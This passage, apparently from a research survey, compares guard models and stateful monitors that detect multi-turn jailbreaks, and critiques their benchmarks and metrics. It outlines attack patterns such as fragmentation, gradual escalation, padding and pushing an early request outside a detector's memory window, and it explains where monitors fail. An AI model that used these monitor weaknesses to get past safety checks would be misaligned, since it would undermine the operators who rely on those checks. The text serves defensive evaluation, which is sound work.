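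History doesn't help every guard against these attacks. Gibbs and colleagues had earlier tested two guards built on general-purpose models, with and without the conversation history. One, based on NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5, missed 45.5% of the attacks when it judged each message alone and 62.2% when it read the whole conversation. For their own guard with GPT-3.5, the misses rose from 5.2% to 17.5%. With GPT-4, neither guard missed any attacks, but NeMo Guardrails also flagged 96% of the ordinary harmless conversations. Gibbs and colleagues didn't report false positives separately for the two input settings, so history may have reduced false alarms here as well. These models are now old, but the result rules out the explanation that full history always helps guards catch coded attacks.

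### Keeping only what the user wrote

The assistant's replies usually make up most of the text in a conversation. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) tested whether a guard can work without these replies. The method deletes them and puts all the user's messages into one list, formatted with dashes, numbers or a layout that resembles computer code. Kim fine-tuned three guards on 779 conversations, either in full or as lists, and tested them on 2,037 conversations from the SafeDialBench benchmark. The table gives recall in percent, averaged over three training runs.

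| Guard | Full conversation | List with dashes | Numbered list | Code layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

Qwen3Guard had the best result on compressed conversations, 93.8% with dashes. These averaged 173 tokens each, compared with 3,231 for the full text. The user's messages are therefore about 5% of what the guard would otherwise read, and removing the rest could reduce dilution.

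But dilution doesn't explain why Qwen3Guard's recall was 60 percentage points lower with the numbered list, which contains the same messages in the same order. Such a large effect from list markers suggests that fine-tuning changed how readily the guard answers "unsafe" in one format but not in the others. Recall also varied between training runs. With dashes, Nemotron's was 43%, 90% and 70% in its three runs.

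Kim doesn't report a false-positive rate for SafeDialBench, which would show whether Qwen3Guard had learned to recognise attacks or just to flag more. All 2,037 conversations in the benchmark fall into six categories of harm, so it apparently contains no harmless ones. As on HarmBench, a guard could reach 100% recall by flagging everything.

Kim does report false positives on a smaller test of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations, but only for Llama Guard and one training run. Llama Guard caught 98% of the attacks and flagged one or two of the harmless conversations (1.1% to 2.2%). With one false alarm, the true rate could be close to 6%. These rates are also for the guard that caught a quarter or less of the attacks on the main benchmark, and they can't be used to estimate the false alarms behind Qwen3Guard's 93.8%.

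In Kim's study, deleting the replies makes a guard far cheaper to run, and some guards can still catch many attacks without them. The study doesn't show how many turns an operator should include, because both inputs contain every user turn.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost everything besides the amount of history.

| Study | What the detector learned from | Attacks in the main replay | Harmless conversations | Better input |
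|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheta and colleagues | Single harmful prompts | 537, written by people | 2,000 real chats | Current turn, on Llama 3.1 |
| Qiu and Li | Labelled texts from the same dataset | 568, coded and split into parts | 328 in the same coded format | All user turns so far |
| Kim | Full conversations or lists of user turns | 2,037 from SafeDialBench | Apparently none | Depends on guard and list format |

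How closely the input resembles the text used to prepare the detector probably matters most. GradSafe does better with a one-turn window than with a long joined history, and the window is closer to the single prompts that its reference direction comes from. JDPI does better with the growing history than with a lone fragment. Qiu and Li chose its threshold on complete prompts that contain the whole attack, and the history comes to resemble those prompts as it grows. Kim's gap between dashes and numbers shows how sensitive a guard can be to format even when the words are identical.

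Sheta and colleagues built a reference direction from multi-turn attacks to give GradSafe a better match, but the AUC fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. The trial had only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, too few to rule out a benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that a new reference alone would solve the problem. JDPI's training also changed the model that produces the vectors, which is a much larger intervention.

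How much a guard should read also depends on the attack. When one turn reveals the attack, as in many of the human-written conversations, earlier turns mostly add noise. But if the attacker has split a code into parts, the guard needs to see the parts together. Crescendo is harder than either for a guard that reads only user turns, because the questions may not reveal the goal even when read together.

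Test size is a weaker explanation for the disagreement, because the main differences in both replay studies are too large to be chance, even with only a few hundred conversations. Small samples are more of a problem for the claims about deployment, such as Kim's one false alarm in 93 or JDPI's zero in 168 ordinary conversations. JDPI's result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%, and it covers only one artificial format.

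To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run both detectors on both sets of attacks, with the same real conversations as the harmless set and the same false-positive rate. They would also need a version of JDPI trained on single turns. Until then, the evidence doesn't support one window size for all guards. An operator can choose a size by replaying the service's recorded conversations through the guard at several window sizes, though the best size may change when attackers change methods.

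### Judging a conversation without the assistant's replies

All three studies removed the assistant's replies from at least some inputs, which particularly affects the results for Llama Guard. Sheta and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 only the user turns. On the human-written attacks, its AUC was 0.45 with three-turn windows and 0.44 with the full history. On the successful Crescendo attacks, its AUC was between 0.14 and 0.19, and it caught none of them at a 10% false-positive rate.

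Scores this far below chance mean that Llama Guard rated the real harmless conversations as less safe than the attacks. Llama Guard looks for content that violates a list of categories, and WildChat includes role-play and sensitive subjects, while Crescendo's questions are polite and general. Some of these "false positives" could be correct under Llama Guard's own policy, because the test labels record whether a conversation is a jailbreak, not whether its content violates that policy.

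The guard's instructions add another difficulty. The Llama Guard 3 prompt reproduced in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) contains an instruction to judge only the last message, as does Llama Guard 4's. An operator who supplies the user turns as separate messages therefore gets a verdict on only the final one. Joining them into one message, as Sheta and colleagues did, makes the instruction cover every turn but produces an odd series of questions with no answers between them.

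Sheta and colleagues justify the restriction by saying they aim to stop an attack before the assistant answers. But that aim only requires withholding the answer the assistant hasn't written yet. At the seventh user turn, a guard can read the replies to the first six without delay, and in a gradual attack those replies may show how far the assistant has already gone. The AUC of 0.14 therefore describes a guard with less information than it would have in practice, even if the operator runs it before every answer.

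Llama Guard's recall in Kim's tests fell from 75% to between 17% and 25% without the replies, which fits the idea that it relies on them. But the format and the training data changed at the same time, and without a false-positive rate, a shift in threshold could explain some of the fall. In a smaller test by Kim, a fine-tuned Llama Guard caught 98% of attacks from user turns alone. These attacks came from MHJ, the same collection that Sheta and colleagues used. So the user turns in these conversations contain usable evidence, at least for a guard trained to look for it. However, the 93 harmless conversations in the test may have been easy to tell apart from the attacks.

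Including the assistant's replies could also make some attacks harder to detect. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examined five successful gradual attacks. Classifiers applied to the assistant's internal activations usually scored the same final answer as less harmful when more of the preceding conversation was included. A guard model is a separate system and may react differently. None of these studies tested this directly by replaying the same attacks through the same guard with and without the earlier replies and comparing recall at the same false-positive rate.

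## Benchmark results for detectors that keep track of earlier turns

The guards in the replay studies started afresh at every turn and scored whatever text the operator gave them. Four stateful detectors published in 2026 track earlier turns in different ways. One keeps running risk signals, one summarises each message as numbers, one checks a list of facts against fixed rules, and one reads the whole dialogue and the answer the assistant is about to give.

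All four developers report good results, but their tests differ in what counts as harmless and in conversation length, which explains much of the variation in scores.

### Running risk signals

The detector from Mishra and colleagues computes three signals after every exchange. The first is topic drift. An embedding model turns the user's opening intent and a summary of the session's current state into vectors, and drift is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Drift rises if a user starts with soup recipes and moves on to function rooms, but it could rise just as much if the user moved on to holiday plans.

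The second signal measures how much sensitive information the assistant has revealed. Software picks out people, organisations and places in the answers and keeps a checklist for each. A person's checklist includes name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each item has a weight between 0.05 for public facts and 0.35 for restricted ones. Let $w_k$ be the weight revealed so far about entity $k$, $w_k^{\max}$ the total weight of its checklist, and $a_k$ the share of items revealed. The signal is

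$$S_2 = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, a_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^{\max}}$$

For one person with six items of equal weight, the signal is 0.125 after three items, 0.58 after five and 1 after six. The square makes the signal climb steeply as a profile nears completion, to reflect that the last few details often identify the person.

The third signal is a decline in refusals. The detector uses a word list to mark answers that refuse or hedge, then fits a straight line through the results for the most recent turns (six by default). The signal rises when the line slopes down, as it would if the user were gradually overcoming the assistant's refusals.

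A fixed formula combines the signals, after rescaling drift and the refusal trend to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R = 0.35 \times \text{drift} + 0.45 \times S_2 + 0.20 \times \text{refusal trend}$$

$R$ is 0.26 when drift is 0.3, the assistant has revealed three of the six items, and the refusal trend is flat (which counts as 0.5). When the assistant reveals the other three items, $R$ rises to 0.66. The session's score is the highest $R$ at any turn.

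Mishra and colleagues also trained a small network, CRA-Net, to replace the formula. At each turn it reads eight numbers, including the three signals, the length of the assistant's answer, the turn number and the score of an ordinary per-turn filter. It combines them with a hidden state carried over from the previous turn:

$$h_t = \text{GRU}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ holds the eight numbers, and a GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a network that learns how much of its old state to keep. Unlike the formula, CRA-Net can learn that a small rise in drift matters more when disclosures are also rising.

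### Harmless twins of the same length

Mishra and colleagues tested both versions on CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 sessions they generated from templates, each with eight user turns. Half are attacks, and half are harmless "twins" on similar topics.

The first version has three families of attack. In fragmentation, the user splits a prohibited request into parts. In conditioning, the user gradually makes the assistant less likely to refuse. In aggregation, the user collects facts about a person that are sensitive only when combined. The table gives the AUC on test sessions, overall and for each family.

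| Detector | All | Fragmentation | Conditioning | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest drift at any turn | 0.553 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Fixed formula | 0.598 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CRA-Net, on reworded sessions | 0.829 | 0.417 | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| CRA-Net, trained without the family tested | – | 0.447 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The formula is nearly perfect on two families and much worse than chance on the third, with an overall AUC of about 0.60. Mishra and colleagues attribute the failure to how well the software recognises names. It easily recognises the names of historical figures such as Marie Curie, who appear in the harmless aggregation twins, but often misses the names of the invented people in the attacks, so the harmless sessions appear to reveal more.

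Drift's AUC of 0.000 on aggregation also points to a possible flaw in the benchmark. Drift ranked every harmless aggregation twin above every attack, so a trained network can separate the two perfectly by reversing the sign for this family. CRA-Net's score of 1.000 on aggregation may therefore reflect a quirk of the templates rather than an ability to detect how personal facts add up. When the training data contained no aggregation sessions, CRA-Net ranked them exactly backwards.

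Rewording exposed a similar weakness. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of every template string, then regenerated the benchmark and repeated the training and testing. CRA-Net's overall score fell from 0.993 to 0.829, and its score on fragmentation, the family closest to a single attack spread over many turns, dropped below chance. A version trained with a penalty for encoding a session's attack family scored 0.919 both before and after the rewording, but only 0.735 on reworded fragmentation.

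They later added two families, one of which surrounds a harmful request with long harmless turns. On this family, the fixed formula scored 0.255 and CRA-Net scored 0.974, so a trained network can handle such padding when its training includes examples of it. When four families were used for training and a fifth was held out for testing, the average AUC on the held-out family was only 0.628, and the AUCs for fragmentation and aggregation stayed below chance.

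Ordinary guards did very well on the same five families when they read the full transcript. Without any training on the benchmark, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an overall AUC of 0.996 and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had 0.992. For sessions of eight user turns, then, an operator who can reread the full transcript gains no accuracy from the running signals. CRA-Net's advantages are speed, since the network itself runs in well under a millisecond per session of this length, and a score at every turn. On the original benchmark, it raised the alarm with an average of 1.8 turns left.

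### CoSafe and the transfer test

Equal length matters because a detector could otherwise separate attacks from negatives by length alone. This is possible on CoSafe, the older dataset, where each of the 750 gradual attacks has three user turns and each of the 1,050 negatives has one. Many of the negatives are themselves direct attacks in a single message, so a detector gets credit for telling long attacks from short ones.

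The fixed formula had an AUC of 0.9999 on this data. When Mishra and colleagues kept the attacks but replaced the negatives with 132 harmless conversations of three user turns each from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats, the AUC fell to 0.083. Real users change the subject often, so their chats drift more than an attacker's questions do. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the text of the transcripts, scored only 0.659 on the original CoSafe comparison, probably because many of the "negatives" were dangerous and it classified them that way.

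Mishra and colleagues also ran a transfer test to see whether CRA-Net works on attacks that people wrote. They trained it only on the reworded synthetic sessions, then tested it on the same 750 CoSafe attacks, which they describe as human-written, and on 222 ShareGPT conversations, all with three user turns.

| Detector | AUC | Harmless chats flagged at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 0.063 | 98.7% |
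| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 16.2% |
| CRA-Net with the family penalty | 0.929 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.695 | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.997 | 100% |

CRA-Net's AUC of 0.919 may overstate how well it generalizes. The attacks and the harmless chats come from different collections, so anything that distinguishes the collections also helps a detector. One of CRA-Net's eight inputs is the length of the assistant's answer, which could easily differ between the two.

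The fixed formula's result makes this concern more serious. Reversing its scores would turn an AUC of 0.063 into 0.937, higher than either version of CRA-Net. A rule that treats conversations with *less* drift and *fewer* disclosures as attacks would therefore score highest among the detectors that track signals, even though it is implausible as an explanation of jailbreaks. A better test would take both classes from one source, for example by having the same people write attacks and harmless conversations for the same assistant.

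The two figures for Qwen3Guard also conflict. If a detector flags every harmless chat at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks, the other 10% of attacks score below every harmless chat, so its AUC can't exceed 0.90. Either at least one figure is wrong or the two were calculated from different scores, so the AUC of 0.997 needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

CRA-Net's threshold transferred to CoSafe less well than its ranking did. At the threshold set on synthetic sessions, it caught 20.7% of the CoSafe attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on ordinary conversations instead. They report that the version with the family penalty then catches every attack in the five-family benchmark while flagging at most 1% of 1,000 ShareGPT sessions. This setting is fragile, because the detector flagged all 1,000 harmless sessions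 at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The reported recall also rises from 90% to 100% as the threshold goes up, which can't happen if the scores and test sessions stay the same. The 90% may be the target used to choose the first threshold, but the claim of perfect recall is doubtful until someone checks it.

### Summaries of messages read by a second network

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a detector that learns its own record of the conversation from text. A language model with 278 million parameters first processes each message separately. It produces one vector of 768 numbers that summarises the message and also keeps a vector for every token.

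A second, smaller network then reads the summaries in order, with markers for position and speaker. It compares each summary with all the others, so it can detect patterns such as a user returning to a request that the assistant refused. It can also refer back to the token vectors of any message when a summary has lost an important detail. It outputs one probability for the whole conversation.

Reading the messages separately takes much less computation. A model that compares every token with every other token in 24 messages of 256 tokens makes about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. Reading the messages one at a time takes about 1.6 million, and the second network adds comparatively little because it works mainly with 25 vectors.

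On a benchmark of 14,038 conversations, the detector had an F1 of 0.939. The best competitor, Claude Opus 4.7, had an F1 of 0.869, with 78.3% recall and a 5.8% false-positive rate. Llama 3.3 70B, given only the last four turns, detected 36.2% of attacks.

Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the second network to see which ones mattered.

| Second stage | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
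| Plain average of the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.960 |
| Looks back at tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% | 0.967 |
| Compares summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% | 0.980 |
| Both | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.987 |

Comparing the summaries accounts for most of the gain in recall, and looking back at the tokens removes false alarms. The plain average had the lowest recall, as expected, because averaging dilutes evidence that appears in only a few turns. The comparison between these versions is better evidence for tracking relations between turns than the comparison with Claude, because all the versions use the same first stage and training data, while Claude had no training on these categories of attack.

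The benchmark favours the detector in other ways. Zscaler selected the test data for its own detector, and its researchers generated about 55% of the attack conversations. The strategies in those conversations, such as gradual escalation and a sudden harmful request late in a harmless chat, also appear in the training data. Most of the harmless test conversations come from the same four public collections as the harmless training data. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared an opening, an ending or a whole text with training examples. This keeps the detector from scoring well by memorising conversations, but it could still learn patterns that come from how the conversations were generated.

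They describe the evaluation as out-of-distribution, which seems too strong given this overlap. The F1 of 0.939 is good evidence of how the detector performs on known attack types, but its performance on new types is much less certain, especially given CRA-Net's failures on families left out of its training.

Conversation length could be another shortcut. Many of the generated attacks have 9 to 32 messages, whereas conversations from the largest harmless source, UltraChat, have 4 to 14. Hu and colleagues added 278 long harmless conversations to counter this, but they don't report how well message count alone would separate the classes. Length also affects their attention analysis, which found that the detector gives late turns more weight in jailbreaks than in harmless conversations, up to 16 times as much at turn 21. They interpret this as a learned sensitivity to escalation. If the harmless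 conversations were shorter on average, they would produce part of this gap regardless of content, because the detector can't give any weight to turn 21 in a conversation of ten turns.

### Rules over sequences of events

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for forbidden sequences of events instead of using a trained detector. Engineers monitor robots and cars for violations of safety rules in the same way.

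SpecGuard first converts each exchange, a user message with its reply, into a set of facts. There are 15 possible facts, such as "the user pursues a harmful goal", "the user asks the assistant to continue", "the reply contains procedural detail" and "the reply is an effective refusal". SpecGuard decides which facts hold by applying 52 matchers, mostly word lists and text patterns in English and Chinese, and then checking that the matches are consistent with each other.

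Ten rules define the forbidden combinations. Four look within one exchange and six look at two neighbouring exchanges. One of the six is

$$\mathbf{F}\big(U_h \wedge \mathbf{X}(U_c \wedge Q)\big)$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point in the conversation" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next exchange". $U_h$ is a harmful goal from the user, $U_c$ is a request to continue, and $Q$ is a reply that gives specific, substantive help without effectively refusing. In the surprise-party example, the rule would match if the user said they wanted to find out where the party was, then wrote "go on", and the assistant described the hall.

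Each rule runs as a small machine with two or three states. For this rule, the machine waits until it detects a harmful goal, then moves to a pending state. If the next exchange contains the continuation and the help, it raises an alarm that stays on. Otherwise it returns to waiting, unless the new exchange contains its own harmful goal. Every alarm lists the rule and the passages that triggered it, so a moderator can check the reasoning, which is much harder with a neural network's score.

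Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations. The last two columns give F1 by the number of exchanges.

| Data | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate | F1, 3–4 exchanges | F1, 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.984 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.943 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.922 | 0.945 |
| SafeMTData | 0.967 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.934 | 0.953 |

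F1 doesn't fall in the longer group on any dataset, which Li and colleagues present as stability across length. But the longer group starts at five exchanges and averages only slightly more. Given the number of exchanges in each dataset, that average must be between 5.1 and 5.2 for English SafeDialBench and between 5.7 and 6.1 for SafeMTData. The result therefore compares conversations of about four exchanges with conversations of about five or six, and has almost no bearing on conversations of fifty. F1 also depends on the share of attacks in each group, so it could rise slightly without any change in detection.

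The competing guards did far worse. The one with the best F1 on each dataset caught 63%, 49% and 58% of the attacks, in the order of the table. But Li and colleagues ran these guards on each exchange alone and counted a conversation as flagged if any exchange was, so only SpecGuard had the conversation history. They didn't include Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, which did so well on full transcripts of CRA-Bench.

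Some of the competitors' AUC values are also unreliable. On SafeMTData, WildGuard has a reported AUC of 0.444, worse than chance, although it caught 53.9% of attacks and flagged only 2.2% of negative conversations. A detector with those rates must have an AUC of at least 0.53. The reported AUC apparently comes from scores that don't match the guard's verdicts, so recall and false-positive rates are a better basis for comparison.

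In a more informative test, Li and colleagues kept the extracted facts unchanged and compared SpecGuard with and without the six rules that span two exchanges. With these rules, it caught 172 more attacks in English SafeDialBench (8.6% of the attacks there), 184 more in SafeMTData (11%) and only 25 more in Chinese SafeDialBench (about 1%). False alarms increased by 14, 5 and 1 respectively. Linking neighbouring exchanges therefore catches more attacks with very few extra false alarms, although most of the attacks in these datasets contain a single exchange that already triggers a rule. One of the single-exchange rules also depends on earlier turns, because it uses the fact that the conversation already concerns a harmful goal.

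The false-positive rates are harder to interpret. SafeDialBench labels a conversation positive only if the assistant violates the policy, whereas SafeMTData labels an attack positive even if the final answer is a refusal. SafeDialBench consists of dialogues designed to test safety, so many of its negative conversations are probably attacks that the assistant resisted. Its false-positive rate therefore doesn't measure how often SpecGuard would flag ordinary chats.

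Rules built on word patterns may also be vulnerable to rewording. Paraphrasing alone lowered CRA-Net's AUC by 0.16, and Li and colleagues didn't test SpecGuard against paraphrasing or against attackers who adapt to it. They prove that the rules work exactly as written when the facts are correct, but the proof doesn't cover how those facts are extracted from the text. They acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers evade them, but argue that defenders gain more because they can inspect and revise explicit rules.

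### The turn that completes the goal

SpecGuard needs some sign of a harmful goal before a rule can match. An attack split skilfully across turns may give no such sign, and the danger comes from the answers combined. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed TurnGate, the monitor in *One Turn Too Late*, for this problem. They define its target as the first turn at which the conversation would contain enough information to achieve the harmful goal.

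TurnGate acts after the assistant has written an answer but before the user receives it. At turn $t$, it reads

$$x_t = (q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde r_t)$$

where $q$ stands for the user's questions, $r$ for the answers already delivered and $\tilde r_t$ for the answer waiting to be sent. It then passes or blocks that answer. For a harmful goal $g$, the turn to catch is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

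where Suff is 1 if a capable person could achieve the goal with the information in $x_t$. If that never happens, $t^*$ is infinite and the monitor shouldn't block anything.

The monitor's input has to include the assistant's pending answer because the same questions can lead to different outcomes. Say a user has learned which halls seat forty people and which allow outside caterers, and now asks which one the family rang last week. If the assistant names the hall, it spoils the surprise. If it replies that it would rather not discuss the family's calls, the user still has only a list of halls. A monitor that reads only the questions must treat both cases the same way, so it will either miss the first or block the second needlessly.

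Hu and colleagues rate a detector higher if it raises its alarm sooner, whereas Shen and colleagues count an alarm before $t^*$ as a mistake, because until then the user has received nothing that would enable harm and may have an innocent purpose. An early block close to $t^*$ can still earn partial credit. If $t^* = 6$ and the monitor blocks at turn 3, the credit is 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on which of three scoring schemes they use. Any block after turn 6 counts as a failure.

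The strict version suits an assistant that routinely answers technical questions, where refusing too early would drive users away. For the most dangerous subjects, an operator might reasonably prefer to stop several turns early, because placing $t^*$ even one turn too late would give the user the last piece of information they need.

To train the monitor, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacker tried different questions, dropped lines of questioning that led to refusals and stopped once it had enough information. They used a similar procedure for 400 harmless goals with the same technical vocabulary. Twenty dialogues per goal gave 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless conversations. They then fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on the labelled turns and trained it further with rewards that depended on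 how close each block came to $t^*$.

Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detects hidden attacks substantially better than existing monitors while refusing few harmless conversations. In live tests, where an attacker chose each question after seeing the previous answers, TurnGate balanced safety and usefulness better than monitors that don't read the assistant's pending answer. The researchers report that it also generalized to other subjects, attack methods and assistant models.

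The live contests improve on replays, where the attacker's messages can't change, because the attacker can respond to the assistant's answers. But a block ends the conversation in this study, so the attacker can't respond to TurnGate's decisions. A real user could reword the blocked question or open a new chat. Ending at the first block also rules out a second attack in the same conversation.

The recorded attacks have a similar limitation. Each one ends at $t^*$, the turn to block, because the attacker stops after succeeding. On these recordings a monitor can flag an attack early, at the right turn or not at all, but it can't flag one late. The label depends on an evaluator's judgment of when the information is sufficient, which is difficult to judge even for a chemist. If the evaluator tends to place that point too late, a monitor trained on its labels will also tend to flag attacks too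 late.

### Length and the fate of early evidence

The four designs treat old evidence very differently, and none of the benchmarks was built to show how much this matters.

| Detector | What happens to old evidence | Length in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Running signals with CRA-Net | Partly kept in checklists, otherwise summarised in the network's state | Held at 8 user turns, or 3 in the transfer test |
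| Hu and colleagues' detector | Cut off beyond the last 24 messages and 256 tokens per message | 2 to 102 messages, without results by length |
| SpecGuard | Kept as facts about earlier goals, but a pending match expires after one exchange | Grouped as 3–4 and 5 or more exchanges |
| TurnGate | Kept as text | Set by how long each attack or harmless search took |

CRA-Bench holds conversation length constant, which prevents the shortcut found in CoSafe but also means it can't measure the effect of length. In the other datasets, conversations of different lengths also differ in topic, attack method and difficulty. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to pad the same attack with increasing numbers of harmless turns, as Chen and colleagues did with single passages. Mishra and colleagues describe an evasion test that inserts harmless turns between fragments of an attack, but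 they report no detection figures for it.

Even without such a test, we can make some predictions from the designs. Suppose a user asks the first question about halls in the opening message, spends the next fifteen messages on recipes and then returns to the party.

Hu and colleagues' detector would no longer have the first question, because it reads only the last 24 messages, about twelve of them from the user. That is less than a quarter of the longest conversation in the benchmark, which has 102 messages. The benchmark is unlikely to show the effect of this limit, because its sudden attacks appear late and its gradual ones become harmful towards the end. An attacker could exploit the limit by asking for the most revealing item first and then chatting until that request was no longer among the last 24 messages.

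The limit on each message could matter in much shorter conversations. Messages in the benchmark average roughly 210 tokens across both speakers, so a limit of 256 probably truncates many of the assistant's longer answers. If the detector keeps the beginning of a message, as is usual, it also cuts off a request placed after a long harmless introduction.

The running signals differ in how they use the first question. Drift uses the opening only as a point of comparison, and the refusal trend excludes anything older than its window. The checklists would keep whatever the assistant revealed about the halls. But keeping everything takes more computation as a session grows. In the code that Mishra and colleagues timed, computing the signals for one new turn took 73 milliseconds in a session of 8 turns and 1.7 seconds in one of 128, because the code processes the whole history again each time.

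For long sessions they therefore suggest keeping only the riskiest and most recent entities, and letting old disclosures decay. They acknowledge that a detector with a short memory may miss an entity that appears at turn 5 and returns at turn 45. A list of halls looks harmless, so the detector would probably drop it early. CRA-Net also compresses the past into 128 numbers, and it learned what to retain from sessions of only eight turns. It is unknown how much it would retain after fifteen turns about cooking.

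SpecGuard might never store the first question, because it keeps earlier goals only if its matchers recognise them as harmful, and a question about which halls seat forty people contains nothing they would flag. If the user had openly stated the goal at the start, the pending match would expire at the first recipe. SpecGuard could then connect the later question to the goal only through a fact about the history, which requires that question to refer back to the goal or fall under the same risk category.

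Of the four, only TurnGate would still have the complete text, including what the assistant said about the halls. It might not use that text, however, because the first answer would be a small part of a long input, and Chen and colleagues found that most guards miss even an openly harmful passage under those conditions.

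## Indirect evidence on several attacks in one dialogue

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well guard models detect separate attacks in the same conversation. Huang and colleagues set up such conversations but measured only speed. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks that run through many separate chats with an AI agent, but each of its 26 attack scenarios contains only one attack, surrounded by harmless work.

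The usual way of labelling conversations is part of the reason. Hu and colleagues gave each of the 98,626 conversations in their dataset a single label. A conversation in which a user obtained harmful help with three different goals has the same label as one with a single successful attack, so nobody can use the labels to count how many attacks a detector caught.

A single "unsafe" label can hide at least four failures. Suppose a user of the household assistant wants to learn both where the surprise party will be and what the present is.

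| Failure | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | A blunt question about the hall triggers an alarm, and the quieter questions about the present go unnoticed | Measured between parts of one attack, not between two attacks |
| Merging | The guard treats both sets of questions as one plan, or as unrelated chat | Measured for messages from separate sessions, not for two attacks in one dialogue |
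| Lost state | The guard blocks the question about the hall and erases its record of the earlier questions about the present | Only expected |
| Tainting | After the alarm, the guard also flags a question about soup | Only expected, with one weak hint |

### Finding every harmful sentence

Measuring per-attack recall requires a detector that points to each attack. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) ran the nearest test in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave three general-purpose language models a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of all the harmful ones.

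The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none was a guard model. The sentences came from three public datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random and repeated each setting 128 times.

The first test used single sentences, half hate speech and half harmless. Llama 3 caught 92% of the hateful ones but flagged 76% of all sentences, which implies a false-positive rate of about 60%. Qwen2.5 caught 79% of the hateful ones, with an implied false-positive rate of 31%. A moderator who ran either model on every sentence of a long conversation would almost always get at least one false alarm.

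To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. Recall and precision both fell, but the exact size of the fall is hard to state because the long-text results appear as curves.

The models were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at finding them. The share they flagged stayed close to the true share even when they picked the wrong sentences. In a hypothetical list of 200 sentences, 20 are harmful, and a model flags 20, of which 12 are harmful. The count is correct, but the model has missed eight harmful sentences and flagged eight harmless ones. An operator who estimates the number of attacks by counting alarms could likewise get the right total even though the guard model missed some attacks and raised false alarms.

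In another test, the length stayed the same while the harmful share rose from 5% to 50%. Precision rose, as it usually does when harmful items are more common. Recall rose too, so each harmful sentence was easier to find when there were more of them, which is the opposite of masking. However, the models also became worse at passing harmless sentences, so they may have flagged more of everything. This is the weak hint of tainting in the table above. The harmful sentences in each list were all of one kind, which the instructions defined, so two attacks with different goals may not make each other easier to find.

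A guard that gives a single verdict can also do better when more of its input is harmful. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests guards on requests to systems that generate video with sound from several kinds of input. A guard called GR-Omni caught 56% of openly harmful requests when one of four inputs was harmful, and 88% when all four were. If each harmful input gave the guard an independent 56% chance of catching the request, it would have caught 96%. The inputs belong to the same request, so a guard that misses one is probably more likely to miss the others. Similar attacks in one dialogue may therefore raise conversation recall by less than the earlier calculation for two attacks predicts, since that calculation assumed independence.

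In lists of 1,500 tokens with a quarter of the text harmful, the models also generally found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last, though Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the datasets. But Chen and colleagues' guards did best when the harmful passage was at either end. The output format might explain the difference. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models had to list the numbers of the harmful sentences in ascending order, so a model that stopped too early would leave out the last ones. A guard that has to list every violation in a conversation might miss later attacks for the same reason.

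Each harmful sentence in these tests was harmful on its own, as were Chen and colleagues' passages, so the tests apply much better to a dialogue with several blunt attacks than to one with several attacks each spread over many turns.

### When a loud attack fills the memory

If a detector with limited memory keeps only the most suspicious messages, one obvious attack can take up all the space. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested something similar. It studies users who split a harmful project across separate sessions with AI agents, none of which has any memory of the others. Each attack scenario had only one of two goals, building a phishing kit or making an incendiary device.

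They compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The first judges each session separately. The second searches all of a user's sessions for the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attack components, then judges those 20 together. The third, Magnet, keeps an inventory of what the assistant has produced for the user. For each session $j$, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and fills in a vector $v_j$ with a 1 for every harmful capability they demonstrate, from a list written by experts. The inventory is

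$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_m$$

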